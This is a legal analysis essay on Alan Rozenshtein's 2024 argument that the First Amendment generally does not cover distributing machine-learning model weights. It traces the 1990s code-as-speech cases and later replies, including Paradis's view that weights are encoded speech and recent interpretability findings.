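# Rozenshtein's argument that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute AI model weights

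## Model weights, free-speech review and the code cases of 1996 to 2001

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how a machine-learning model turns an input into an output. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. How far the US government may restrict such publication depends partly on the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech".

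In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that publishing weights is generally not speech that the First Amendment protects, because weights mainly serve as instructions to machines. His claim is only about constitutional law, and he generally supports open models as a matter of policy. He bases the argument on the nature of weights and on three lawsuits over computer code that courts ruled on between 1996 and 2001.

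### Weights, source code and object code

Source code is a program written in a language that people can read, such as Python or C. A processor cannot run it directly, so another program, usually a compiler, first translates it into object code, which consists of 0s and 1s.

Weights come about in another way. The following lines of Python train a very small model to estimate the price of a flat from its size:

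```
import numpy as np
sizes  = np.array([50, 80, 100, 120])    # square metres
prices = np.array([150, 230, 290, 345])  # thousands of dollars
weights = np.polyfit(sizes, prices, 1)   # fit a straight line
print(weights)
```

The program prints this:

```
[2.79906542 8.8317757 ]
```

Those two numbers are the model's weights. To estimate the price of a 90-square-metre flat, a computer multiplies 90 by the first number and adds the second, which gives about 261,000 dollars. Running a trained model on an input is called inference. The two numbers came from the data; no programmer chose them, and no compiler translated them from source code. A separate program has to read them and do the arithmetic, because a processor cannot execute them as it executes object code.

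With two weights, a person can still see what each one means (every extra square metre adds about 2,800 dollars), but this quickly becomes impossible as the number of weights grows. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and printing them at 500 to the page would take 14 million pages. Rozenshtein makes the same comparison by setting a toy model's code beside its weights, and observes that even a skilled engineer could not say what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it by computer.

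### How a court handles a free-speech claim

A court first decides coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all. If it does, the court then decides protection, which is whether the amendment shields the activity from a particular rule after weighing the government's reasons. The Third Circuit draws this distinction in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), using the work of the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, for whom a covered act is entitled to consideration but not guaranteed to win. Some judges, however, write "protected" when they mean "covered".

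If the First Amendment covers an activity, the court then chooses a level of scrutiny, and that choice often decides the case. Courts apply strict scrutiny when the government restricts speech because of its content. The rule must then be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which means using the "least restrictive means available", as the Second Circuit put it in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). When a rule has another purpose and burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, the rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no more than needed. Later decisions relaxed the last requirement slightly, and a rule now fails it only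 if it burdens "substantially more speech than is necessary".

Courts treat prior restraints separately and more harshly, starting from a heavy presumption that they are invalid. A prior restraint is a rule or order that forbids publication in advance or requires permission for it. A licensing scheme can sometimes survive if it has the safeguards the Supreme Court listed in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965): a short, fixed time for the decision, prompt review by a judge, and a requirement that the censor go to court and prove the case for suppression. An export licence is permission in advance, so when the government required licences for encryption software in the 1990s, opponents attacked the rules as prior restraints.

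### Bernstein: a licence to publish four pages of code

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. He had set it out in an academic paper and two C programs, and later added instructions in plain English. The department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to "export" any of it. He sued in February 1995.

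Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal district judge in Northern California, ruled in April 1996 that Snuffle's source code was speech. EFF (1996), the digital-rights group that backed the suit, announced this as the first such ruling by a US court. Patel saw "no meaningful difference" between computer language and German or French. She accepted that Snuffle might be "essentially functional" but held that this did not take it out of "the realm of speech" (quoted in Froomkin, 1996). According to Rozenshtein, she also considered object code to be language because the compiled program still contains the text of the source program. Even that generous theory does not apply well to weights, since training does not translate a text that someone wrote. Patel's looser remark that language may inform "either a computer or those who can read it" would better support a publisher of weights.

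Patel struck down the State Department's licensing rules in December 1996. The government had just moved regulation of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, and she struck down that department's rules in August 1997. Under the Commerce rules, posting encryption software on the internet where foreigners could reach it counted as an export, although the same code printed in a book generally needed no licence. Officials could refuse a licence if they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred the application to the President, and no court could review a final refusal.

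In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's judgment two to one, on narrower grounds. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion rests on evidence about how cryptographers work. She found that they write source code for one another "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", because it states a method exactly and lets colleagues test it. One expert, Harold Abelson of MIT, had shown the court an ancient method for finding square roots, first in English and then in the programming language Lisp. Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages, and nobody could encrypt anything with it without first adding a missing component and compiling the whole.

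The government answered that source code, unlike a blueprint or a recipe, can control a machine without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher replied that source code cannot control a computer until someone compiles it, and that people read it before then. More importantly, he argued, if any "direct functionality" were enough to cancel constitutional protection, the government could require licenses for ordinary speech once computers could follow spoken commands.

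The Ninth Circuit expressed no view on object code, for which it had no evidence of expressive use. It did not hold that all software is expressive ("Much of it surely is not"), and it did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. It struck down the rules because they restricted scientific expression while giving officials unlimited discretion and lacking safeguards. The court left in place an order that also covered object code and other encryption technology, but only because it would not rewrite the regulations line by line to separate the valid parts from the rest.

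Judge Thomas Nelson, in dissent, thought encryption source code was "more like conduct than speech" because most people who obtain it want to encrypt messages, not read the code. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but acknowledged that Nelson's point about function had force, so the majority was less solid than the vote suggests.

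On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing before a larger panel in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) and withdrew the earlier opinion, which therefore binds no court. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department then settled with Bernstein, but the chronology in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* lists no settlement. According to that chronology, the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and Bernstein challenged the new rules too. It records that Patel ruled for the government in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. Bernstein's summary on cr.yp.to gives the ground as ripeness, a closely related doctrine about suing too early. Brockmeier (2003), in *Bernstein wins, sort of*, reports that the claims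 against the Commerce Department were dismissed in July and those against the State Department in October.

These labels and dates differ slightly, but the substance is the same. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) recounts that a government lawyer assured the court that officials would not enforce parts of the rules against researchers like him, and that Patel dismissed the case because of those assurances. She left him free to return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement". The references to a settlement look like a mistake, and no court ever ruled on whether the revised regulations were constitutional.

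### Junger: the musical score

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a licence, but he would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled software. Junger challenged the rules themselves instead of applying for a licence. He lost in the district court, which held that people export encryption source code overwhelmingly "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas".

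The Sixth Circuit reversed that judgment in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The court reasoned that the First Amendment covers musical scores, which musicians use to communicate even though most people cannot read them, and that programmers communicate through source code in the same way. Code's function therefore does not determine whether the First Amendment covers it, but does matter when a court weighs the government's interest in regulating it. For that step, the court pointed to intermediate scrutiny under *O'Brien*. The government would have to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural", although national security could outweigh the interest in free exchange.

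The opinion goes further than *Bernstein* in one respect, because its reasoning applies to source code in general and does not depend on how a particular profession uses it. Junger's victory was modest. The Commerce Department had amended its rules after the oral argument, so the Sixth Circuit returned the case to the district court to consider the new version, including whether Junger could challenge it at all. The court wrote that the First Amendment "protects" source code, but under the stricter distinction between coverage and protection, it decided only that source code is covered and left open whether it is protected.

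### Corley: covered, and still banned

Movie studios encrypt DVDs to prevent copying. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two collaborators wrote DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted an article about DeCSS on his website with the program's source code and object code. He later testified that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids trafficking in tools designed mainly to get around such protections. A district court ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it.

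On appeal, the Second Circuit had to address its own decision of the previous year in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*. The defendants sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and they urged customers to obey it "with no second-guessing". The court had held that software sold for use in that way was not speech, because its instructions were meant to bypass the customer's judgment. In *Corley*, the court built on this holding by distinguishing between the audiences a programmer might address. Communication with the computer is never protected, while communication with the program's user may or may not be. The First Amendment does apply to communication with another programmer, who can read the code and learn from it, an audience the court had not considered in *Vartuli*.

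First Amendment protection applies to object code too. The court observed that a novel written out in 0s and 1s would still be a novel, and that undisputed evidence showed experienced programmers can and often do read object code. How easily people understand a work is "irrelevant to the constitutional inquiry". This is the most helpful passage in the three cases for anyone defending the publication of weights.

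A footnote in the same opinion is less helpful. The law professor Orin Kerr had objected to *Junger* on the ground that everything conveys information about itself. Someone who is handed a padlock will learn how padlocks work, yet a padlock is not speech. The Second Circuit replied that code differs from a padlock because it uses "a notational system comprehensible by humans". Weights are in a notation, since they are numbers, but it is far from obvious that anyone comprehends them in that notation.

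Corley still lost. Unlike a recipe, which a cook must understand and follow, DeCSS needed only a click to work. The court concluded that code has a speech part and a non-speech part, and that the order against Corley targeted the non-speech part, the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a film. It compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys that happen to have slogans engraved on them. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. Preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films was a substantial interest, and Corley had not suggested any narrower way to stop the instant worldwide distribution of a working program. It did not matter that any misuse would come later and from other people, because the court agreed with the trial judge that people will use such a program once it is on the internet.

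### "Code is speech"

These cases give some support to the slogan "code is speech." *Junger* and *Corley* remain good law in their circuits, and under both, a person does not lose a First Amendment claim merely because they wrote in code or because the code makes a machine do something. *Junger* comes close to supporting the full slogan for source code. But no appeals court in this period held that all code is covered, and the software in *Vartuli* was not. Rozenshtein therefore reads the cases as establishing only that code may be speech, and the Third Circuit has since read them similarly.

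First Amendment coverage also did not give anyone a lasting right to publish. Corley's files were covered, but he still had to take them down. The only appellate ruling that struck down a restriction was the withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*, which was based on flaws in the design of a licensing scheme that a government could in principle fix.

A bigger difficulty in applying the three cases to weights is that the parties disputed so few of the facts. The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers express ideas in source code, and in *Corley* no one rebutted the evidence that programmers read object code. A publisher of weights could not count on the same concession. It would have to prove that people learn something from a list of 7 billion numbers, and persuade a court that learning from the list by computer analysis is close enough to reading it.

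## Rozenshtein's argument of April 2024

### The consultation on open-weight models

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to consult the public on open-weight models. In February 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. NTIA received 332 comments.

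Another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs export controls. Its head, Alan Estevez, had said in December 2023 that his staff were discussing large language models, and advocates of open models were worried. On 25 March 2024, 23 organisations and 24 academics sent the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, a letter titled *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, led it. Most of the letter is about policy. The signatories asked officials to measure "marginal risk", the danger an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models and older tools. Their constitutional argument is limited to one clause, which says that broad export controls on weights "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", and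 a footnote citing *Junger* and *Bernstein* for the possibility that a court would agree.

Rozenshtein published his reply ten days later. He read the signatories as implying that the First Amendment protects weights as it protects source code, and he disagreed.

On policy, NTIA largely sided with the signatories. In July, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for now. It recommended that officials gather evidence about specific risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting weights. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It also pointed out that a developer cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them, so a restriction must come before publication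 to be effective. On the First Amendment, NTIA said only, in one sentence, that some commenters thought it would protect the sharing of weights.

### The argument step by step

Rozenshtein does not number his steps, but the argument runs as follows:

1. *Bernstein* shows only that code can be speech. Being code does not stop something from being speech, and does not make it speech either.
2. Conveying information cannot be enough to make something speech, because every object and every act conveys information about itself.
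3. Code counts as speech when people use it much as they use ordinary language or scientific and musical notation, so that its expressive role outweighs its functional one.
4. People generally use model weights to run models, and nobody can read them.
5. The First Amendment therefore does not, as a rule, cover the distribution of weights.

This is a conclusion about coverage. Rozenshtein writes "protected", as many judges do, but he means that a court would have no reason to ask whether the government has adequately justified a rule. If he is right, the publisher of an ordinary model has no free-speech claim against an export licence requirement, and no level of scrutiny applies. He does not extend the conclusion to the research papers and human-readable source code behind a model. The word "general" in his title also leaves room for exceptions, and he turns to intermediate scrutiny for only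 one of them.

Few lawyers would dispute the opening step, which Rozenshtein himself calls "downright banal". The others need more defence.

### Padlocks and bank robberies

The point about information comes from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* in 2000. The Sixth Circuit had called source code an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas" about programming. Kerr replied that the same is true of everything else. A padlock shows how padlocks work, robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery, and kicking someone in the shins conveys the concept of doing so. If conveying information were enough for protection, he argued, the First Amendment would cover all conduct, erasing the line between speech and conduct.

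Kerr's point defeats one common argument for open weights. The signatories of the March letter noted that auditors who can examine a model's internals can test it more thoroughly than auditors who can only send it questions. That is a good reason to publish weights, but it fails as a constitutional argument because the auditor learns about the model by taking it apart, just as someone could learn about a padlock.

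The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) made an argument that is harder to dismiss in this way, in its own comments to NTIA two days after the joint letter. It conceded that weights "are not code" and that people cannot comprehend them directly, which "may prove to be an important distinction" from the encryption cases. But it argued that weights are more expressive than encryption software, and "uniquely so", because they reflect the vast amount of human language or imagery in the training data and because users can "read" them with inference software. A language model's weights carry information about how people write, whereas a padlock carries information only about padlocks. Kerr's examples do not address this difference, so Rozenshtein has to rely on the rest of his argument.

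### Weighing expression against function

Rozenshtein's argument rests mainly on the claim that code is speech only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He admits that this creates a spectrum "with no clear dividing line", but he places model weights firmly at the non-speech end.

The standard has little support in the cases. The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* gave weight to what the code does only after finding that the First Amendment covered it. Rozenshtein acknowledges that the Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* declined to say when function might outweigh expression. He can draw some support from *Vartuli*, a case about currency-trading software, and from Judge Nelson's dissent in *Bernstein*, which was based on what most people want encryption code for. A court could still adopt his standard for weights, but *Junger* and *Corley* do not require it and arguably weigh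 against it.

A court that considers function at the outset can dismiss the publisher's claim without asking the government to justify the rule. If the court considers function later, it will want evidence that the harms are real and that the rule addresses them without burdening too much speech.

### How people use weights, and whether anyone can read them

Near the start of the article, Rozenshtein writes that weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions", but in the subtitle and later in the text he uses "primarily" instead of "solely". If "solely" were right, there would be no other function to weigh. Only "primarily" fits the rest of the article, where he accepts that weights are in some sense a compressed version of the training data and that a person might publish them to make a political point.

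The weaker word makes the argument depend on the model. Anyone can read the two weights in a model that relates the price of a flat to its size, and an economist who printed them in a journal would be reporting a finding, which is plainly speech. Rozenshtein's claim is much easier to defend for models with billions of weights, which are also the ones that governments might want to control. But the claim cannot cover all weights, and he does not say how many a model must have before it applies.

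"Instructions" is also a loose word for weights, which are numbers that a separate program reads. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), a law-review article circulated in draft in August 2025, describes weights as storing what a model has learned "as compressed knowledge", while source code establishes the model's architecture. That description is less convenient for Rozenshtein's argument, and a lawyer for a publisher of weights would want to quote it. It would not win the case alone, since a file can contain no instructions and still be useful only for running a machine.

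His comparison with object code is a more serious problem. Because people cannot understand weights without running or computationally analysing the model, he likens them to the 0s and 1s of a compiled program, and says that courts have "wisely avoided" repeating Judge Patel's mistaken view of object code as protected expression. This is hard to reconcile with *Corley*, in which the Second Circuit said that the First Amendment does apply to object code. CDT cited the case for that point in its comments to NTIA. Rozenshtein's summary of *Corley* mentions only source code. His sentence could be defended by reading "protected" strictly, to mean that the First Amendment claim succeeds, since Corley lost. But elsewhere in the article he uses the word to mean covered by the First Amendment.

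The slip matters because object code is the closest thing to weights in the older cases. Rozenshtein must distinguish a leading decision against him, the Second Circuit's in *Corley*, and does not have a line of decisions on his side. He probably can distinguish it, because the court relied on evidence that programmers read object code, and he doubts that anyone will ever read weights. If he is right, a publisher of weights would struggle to find witnesses who could give similar evidence.

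### The objection from scientific data

Rozenshtein himself raises the objection that the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer may be protected as scientific data, though it presumably means as little to a human reader as a list of weights does. If so, being unreadable does not by itself disqualify weights from protection.

He again appeals to primary use. Even if the First Amendment protects scientific data, he writes, people use weights mainly as part of what makes a computer perform inference, not as "an abstract description of some underlying reality". He concedes little about data, because the principle he quotes, that the First Amendment protects works with serious scientific value, comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), a Supreme Court case about obscenity.

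The answer is convincing for someone who downloads a chatbot to chat with it, but it needs more work as a general distinction between weights and data. Biologists also need software to study a whole genome, so processing by a computer cannot be what separates the two. Rozenshtein needs a difference in what the software does. Analysing a genome reveals facts about an organism, while inference usually produces something new, such as an answer to a user's question. CDT in effect denies that difference when it claims that people "read" weights by running them. The dispute then moves from the weights themselves to the model's output, which the April article hardly discusses.

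### Users' rights and the video-game comparison

The first of two exceptions concerns people who want to use a model. Rozenshtein writes that a limit on transmitting weights might violate their rights if it keeps them from running the model. He compares this to a ban on selling a video game, which the government could not impose even though, in his view, the game's object code is not itself protected.

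Rozenshtein may concede more than he intends with this comparison. The video game industry, not players, brought the challenge in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. If a model is like a game, its publisher could presumably sue too, and the exception would cover much of what the rule excludes. Rozenshtein could reply that a game has a plot and characters created by its makers, whereas a model's answers depend on what users ask. He returned to the First Amendment in June 2024, in an article with the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield.

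In April he also limited the exception by arguing that most users, including the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, rely on closed or cloud-hosted models and so "don't need access to model weights".

This is true of most users, but it leaves out the people for whom weights matter most. NTIA noted that users who run a model on their own computers avoid sharing data with its developer, which can be important in healthcare and finance. Users can also train an open model further on a language or cultural setting that its developer neglected. Businesses told the Center for Democracy & Technology that companies offering closed models often change versions and terms of service, which makes it hard to keep a product stable. Even a customer who rents an open model from a cloud company depends on that company having the weights.

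For these people, a ban on distributing weights could amount to a ban on using the model they need. If there is a right to use a model, each user has it, so a hospital would have it even if most people use ChatGPT. A court would consider the availability of hosted models later, when it asks how much speech the rule burdens.

### Publishing weights as protest

The other exception is for distribution that carries a message of its own. Someone might publish weights to show opposition to the regulation of AI, as O'Brien burned his draft card to oppose the war. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would then apply, but he thinks the government would still win if its rule passed intermediate scrutiny.

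Rozenshtein treats that test as a fallback for rare cases. It would also be the natural test to apply if a court rejected his main argument and treated weights as the *Corley* court treated DeCSS. The government could well win under that test too, as the film studios did in *Corley*.

The fallback does not address prior restraint. The studios had asked a judge for an order against a particular file, whereas licensing rules like those in *Bernstein* require permission before publication. CDT warned NTIA that a licensing requirement for weights would "almost certainly fail" without strong procedural safeguards, which the rules in *Bernstein* had lacked. It thought rules that apply after publication would have a better chance. But such rules may come too late to stop copies of weights from spreading, so the government has most reason to require permission in advance, which is the hardest kind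 of rule to defend. Rozenshtein's argument avoids this problem only if he is right that the First Amendment does not cover weights.

### His views on openness as policy

Rozenshtein ends the April article by saying that he generally supports open models and that both industry and government should encourage them. His First Amendment argument is about whether the government may restrict them, which is a separate question from whether it should.

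His later writing on the policy question is more qualified. In October 2024 he published *Open-Access AI* with Parth Nobel, a doctoral student in electrical engineering, and Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor. In the article, they dispute Mark Zuckerberg's comparison of Meta's Llama models to Linux, the open-source operating system (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024). Llama 3.2's licence ruled out certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Meta also did not release the training data, so outsiders could not rebuild the model, though they could adapt it, for instance by training it further on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics. The three compare rebuilding it to trying to work out from a finished cake exactly how someone baked it.

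They accept that open weights make customisation cheaper and let many more people look for flaws. But Meta keeps control over the next version, and a determined user can remove a model's safeguards for less than $200. They conclude that it is uncertain whether open models will repeat the successes of open-source software in innovation, safety and competition.

In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel and colleagues go further and reject the choice between "open" and "closed". They divide an AI system into seven components, including computing power, training data and weights, and judge the openness of each separately. They want the law to encourage developers to disclose system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour, and to discourage "unfettered openness" of weights where that endangers safety or national security. But they oppose broad export restrictions on open-weight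 models. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export, so they expect such restrictions to cripple American open development. They would rather the government controlled access to advanced chips.

They also discuss the constitutional question, calling it unresolved whether weights count as expression and citing Rozenshtein's April 2024 article as one side of the debate. But they predict "formidable First Amendment barriers" for export controls on open weights, and write that the logic of *Bernstein* raises serious questions about treating publication as conduct. That is close to the warning in the CDT and Mozilla letter that Rozenshtein had set out to rebut. The two positions are compatible if the joint article is a prediction of what would happen in litigation and the earlier one an argument for how judges ought to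 rule, and three co-authors need not agree on every sentence. Still, the forecast Rozenshtein co-wrote in August 2025 is considerably less favourable to the government than his own argument implies.

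## Replies since 2024: are a language model's weights speech?

In May 2024 the California Senate passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models. Critics said it violated the First Amendment, partly because it would make weights harder to distribute. Rozenshtein and the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield replied in June with a Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. The three disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the constitutional objection was weak.

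### SB 1047 and the test for expressive conduct

The bill applied to models trained with very large amounts of computing power and to models of equal capability. As it stood in June, a developer could comply by certifying that it had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon capable of mass casualties. A developer who could not certify this had to take precautions to stop users from misusing the model. The developer of an open-weight model probably could not do so, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The bill would therefore have limited open releases only of models whose developers could not certify them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and no court ruled on it.

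In April, Rozenshtein relied mainly on how people use weights. In the June article, the three add an argument about authorship, concluding that weights "will almost never be the expression of any human being". They argue that no human writes weights, because a training process produces them, and that no human can read them either. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin to understand one medium-sized model.

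They then apply the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct from *Spence v. Washington* (1974), in which a student hung an American flag from his window with a peace symbol taped to it. Under the test, conduct counts as expression if the person intends to convey a particularized message and the people who see the conduct are likely to understand the message. The three argue that a developer who publishes weights has put no such message into the numbers and that nobody could extract one from them.

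This argument works only if publishing weights is conduct rather than speech. Courts do not apply the *Spence* test to poems or abstract paintings. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a St Patrick's Day parade, the Supreme Court said that protection does not depend on a "narrow, succinctly articulable message". Someone who thinks weights are a form of text or a compilation of texts will say that the test does not apply to weights either.

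The article's other main point is that SB 1047 restricted weights because of what they do, not because of anything they express. The article says courts have "repeatedly upheld" restrictions of this type even on source code. That is fair for software that breaks copy protection. The court in *Corley* upheld such a restriction, and *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) describes a similar government win in the D.C. Circuit in 2022. But the courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* did not uphold the restrictions before them.

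If a court found something expressive in weights, the three expect the bill would still survive intermediate scrutiny. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They accept that California could not reject safety certificates without reading them, or set standards intended to be impossible for any model to pass. But they do not discuss prior restraint, and a rule that lets officials reject a certificate before a model is released begins to resemble the licensing scheme in *Bernstein*.

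They also concede more than Rozenshtein did in April. They do not claim that weights have "no First Amendment dimension at all", and they describe AI systems as tools for expression, which receive some protection, though less than speech itself. If weights are such tools, the government has to give a reason for restricting them that a court will accept, which it usually would not have to do under the April argument.

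### Paradis's reply: weights as encoded speech

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia Law School, took the opposite view a month later in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He begins by distinguishing an AI system's algorithms from its weights. The algorithms are instructions for turning a prompt into numbers, doing the arithmetic and choosing the next word. The weights are the data the algorithms operate on, and they usually stay the same while the system runs.

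He thinks the difference matters because courts have long let governments restrict instructions, including those for evading tax, making drugs and carrying out a contract killing. Courts generally treat such restrictions as limits on expressive conduct and apply intermediate scrutiny. Restrictions on most algorithms would get the same scrutiny. A language model's weights, however, represent a vast body of writing, and Paradis argues that laws against creating or distributing "pure speech" must pass strict scrutiny.

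Paradis answers the point about authorship by arguing that people choose what a model learns from. Developers make subtle judgements about which texts to include and how much weight to give them, and copyright law protects compilations for their selection and arrangement. He also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024), then less than four weeks old, which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social-media platforms could moderate users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority added, as guidance, that a platform engages in expression when it selects, orders and labels other people's posts for its main feed, much as a newspaper does with its opinion page. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the selection of training data differently.

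On readability, he points out that the pits on a CD-ROM and the raw bytes of a digital image are speech, even though nobody can read them without software. He concedes that a language model abstracts its material far more than ordinary compression does, and that it generally does not convey distinct ideas as a sentence does, but he doubts that either fact matters under existing law. The First Amendment covers instrumental music, for example, which has no literal meaning.

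Paradis also thinks weights can carry a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different results from one trained only on MSNBC's. Chinese regulators seem to agree, since they review training data as well as answers, and developers there remove material the authorities dislike.

He confines the claim to language models. He assumes that a model trained on Go moves or protein structures has only whatever protection scientific data has. He also thinks language models could still be regulated under strict scrutiny. Libel, obscenity and intellectual-property law would still apply, and lawmakers could forbid AI systems to produce instructions for making illegal drugs.

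### Data or instructions

The distinction between data and instructions is sound computer science, but it settles less than Paradis hopes. A court could accept everything Paradis says about how the software works and still rule either way on whether weights are speech. The two weights in the flat-price model are data to the program that reads them, yet they also determine what price it prints. In the 2024 law-review article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib calls weights "code" because they supply the rules that determine a model's outputs. Atkinson and colleagues agree with Paradis that models are not code, but still conclude that models are not speech.

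### One file, many answers

The comparison with a CD is more important, because it is Paradis's main answer to the claim that nobody can read weights. A music CD holds one recording, and every listener hears what the musicians chose to release. A language model has no such fixed content. The same model can write a speech for a tax cut and another against it, and most of what it writes is new text that appears nowhere in its training data.

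A model's contradictory answers cannot alone be the problem, since the books in a library also contradict one another, and the parade in *Hurley* included conflicting messages. But each library book has an author, and the librarian could read it, whereas a developer cannot read through a model's future answers in the same way.

The CD comparison fits the text that a model has memorised. Models can sometimes reproduce passages almost word for word, so their weights do hold encoded copies of some things people wrote. But people don't download models mainly to recover those passages, and a government that feared bioweapons would not be trying to suppress them. Paradis also needs the rest of the model to count as speech, and he relies on the developer's choice of data to argue that it does.

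### Does the choice of data protect the file?

In the cases behind *Moody*, the audience sees the compilation. Readers of an opinion page, for example, read the columns that the editor picked. A training dataset is also a compilation, and a ban on publishing one would raise a serious First Amendment problem. But an algorithm turns the dataset into weights, and people who download the weights cannot read the documents that the developer chose. Atkinson and colleagues call the model "merely a representation or abstraction of these choices". A right to choose the documents does not by itself make the weights speech, just as an engineer's right to choose which books to study does not make the pump she later designs speech.

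Paradis can reply that a model, unlike a pump, produces language. If a model's slant reaches its users, so does the developer's selection of training text, which is why the Fox News example helps him. But the example does not reflect how companies build large models. A channel that broadcast talk around the clock at 150 words a minute would produce about 79 million words a year, or roughly 2 billion since Fox News began in 1996. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on the equivalent of several hundred billion words. Anyone who wanted a capable Fox News model would probably take a general one and train it further on the transcripts. Salib accepts that this kind of tuning might itself be expressive. The developer of a general model usually has the opposite aim, to make it able to discuss anything from any side.

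The curation argument also may not lead to strict scrutiny. Florida and Texas tried to change what platforms showed their users, whereas SB 1047 did not specify which texts developers should train on. In the *Turner* cases of the 1990s, the Supreme Court found that cable companies express themselves by choosing channels, but it applied intermediate scrutiny and eventually upheld a rule requiring them to carry local stations. Courts apply the same test to other rules that don't depend on the content of speech, such as limits on noise.

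Much would therefore depend on how lawmakers wrote the rule. A rule based on computing power would apply regardless of what a model has learned. It is harder to call a rule content-neutral if it depends on whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, and Salib himself says that many safety laws would count as content-based if outputs were protected speech. Paradis's argument is stronger against this second kind of rule, which also targets the danger most directly.

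Judges may read *Moody* narrowly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of only five justices who joined the majority opinion in full (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), wrote separately to ask whether an algorithm that just shows people what they will like, or an AI tool told to remove "hateful" posts, carries out any human's expressive choice. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on personalised feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises the ruling for protecting a platform when it blocks speech but not when it recommends it. If other courts make the same distinction, a developer who deliberately keeps material out of a training set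 would have a better claim than one who relies on a chatbot's answers to its users.

### What interpretability research changes

Both sides in 2024 assumed that nobody can read raw weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, have since made some progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and could see it represent "Texas" before answering "Austin". They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which most weights are zero, so that a person can trace the few connections behind a simple task.

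These results show that weights are not entirely unintelligible. They do not refute Rozenshtein, because he had already allowed for running a model or analysing it by computer, and the Anthropic team did both.

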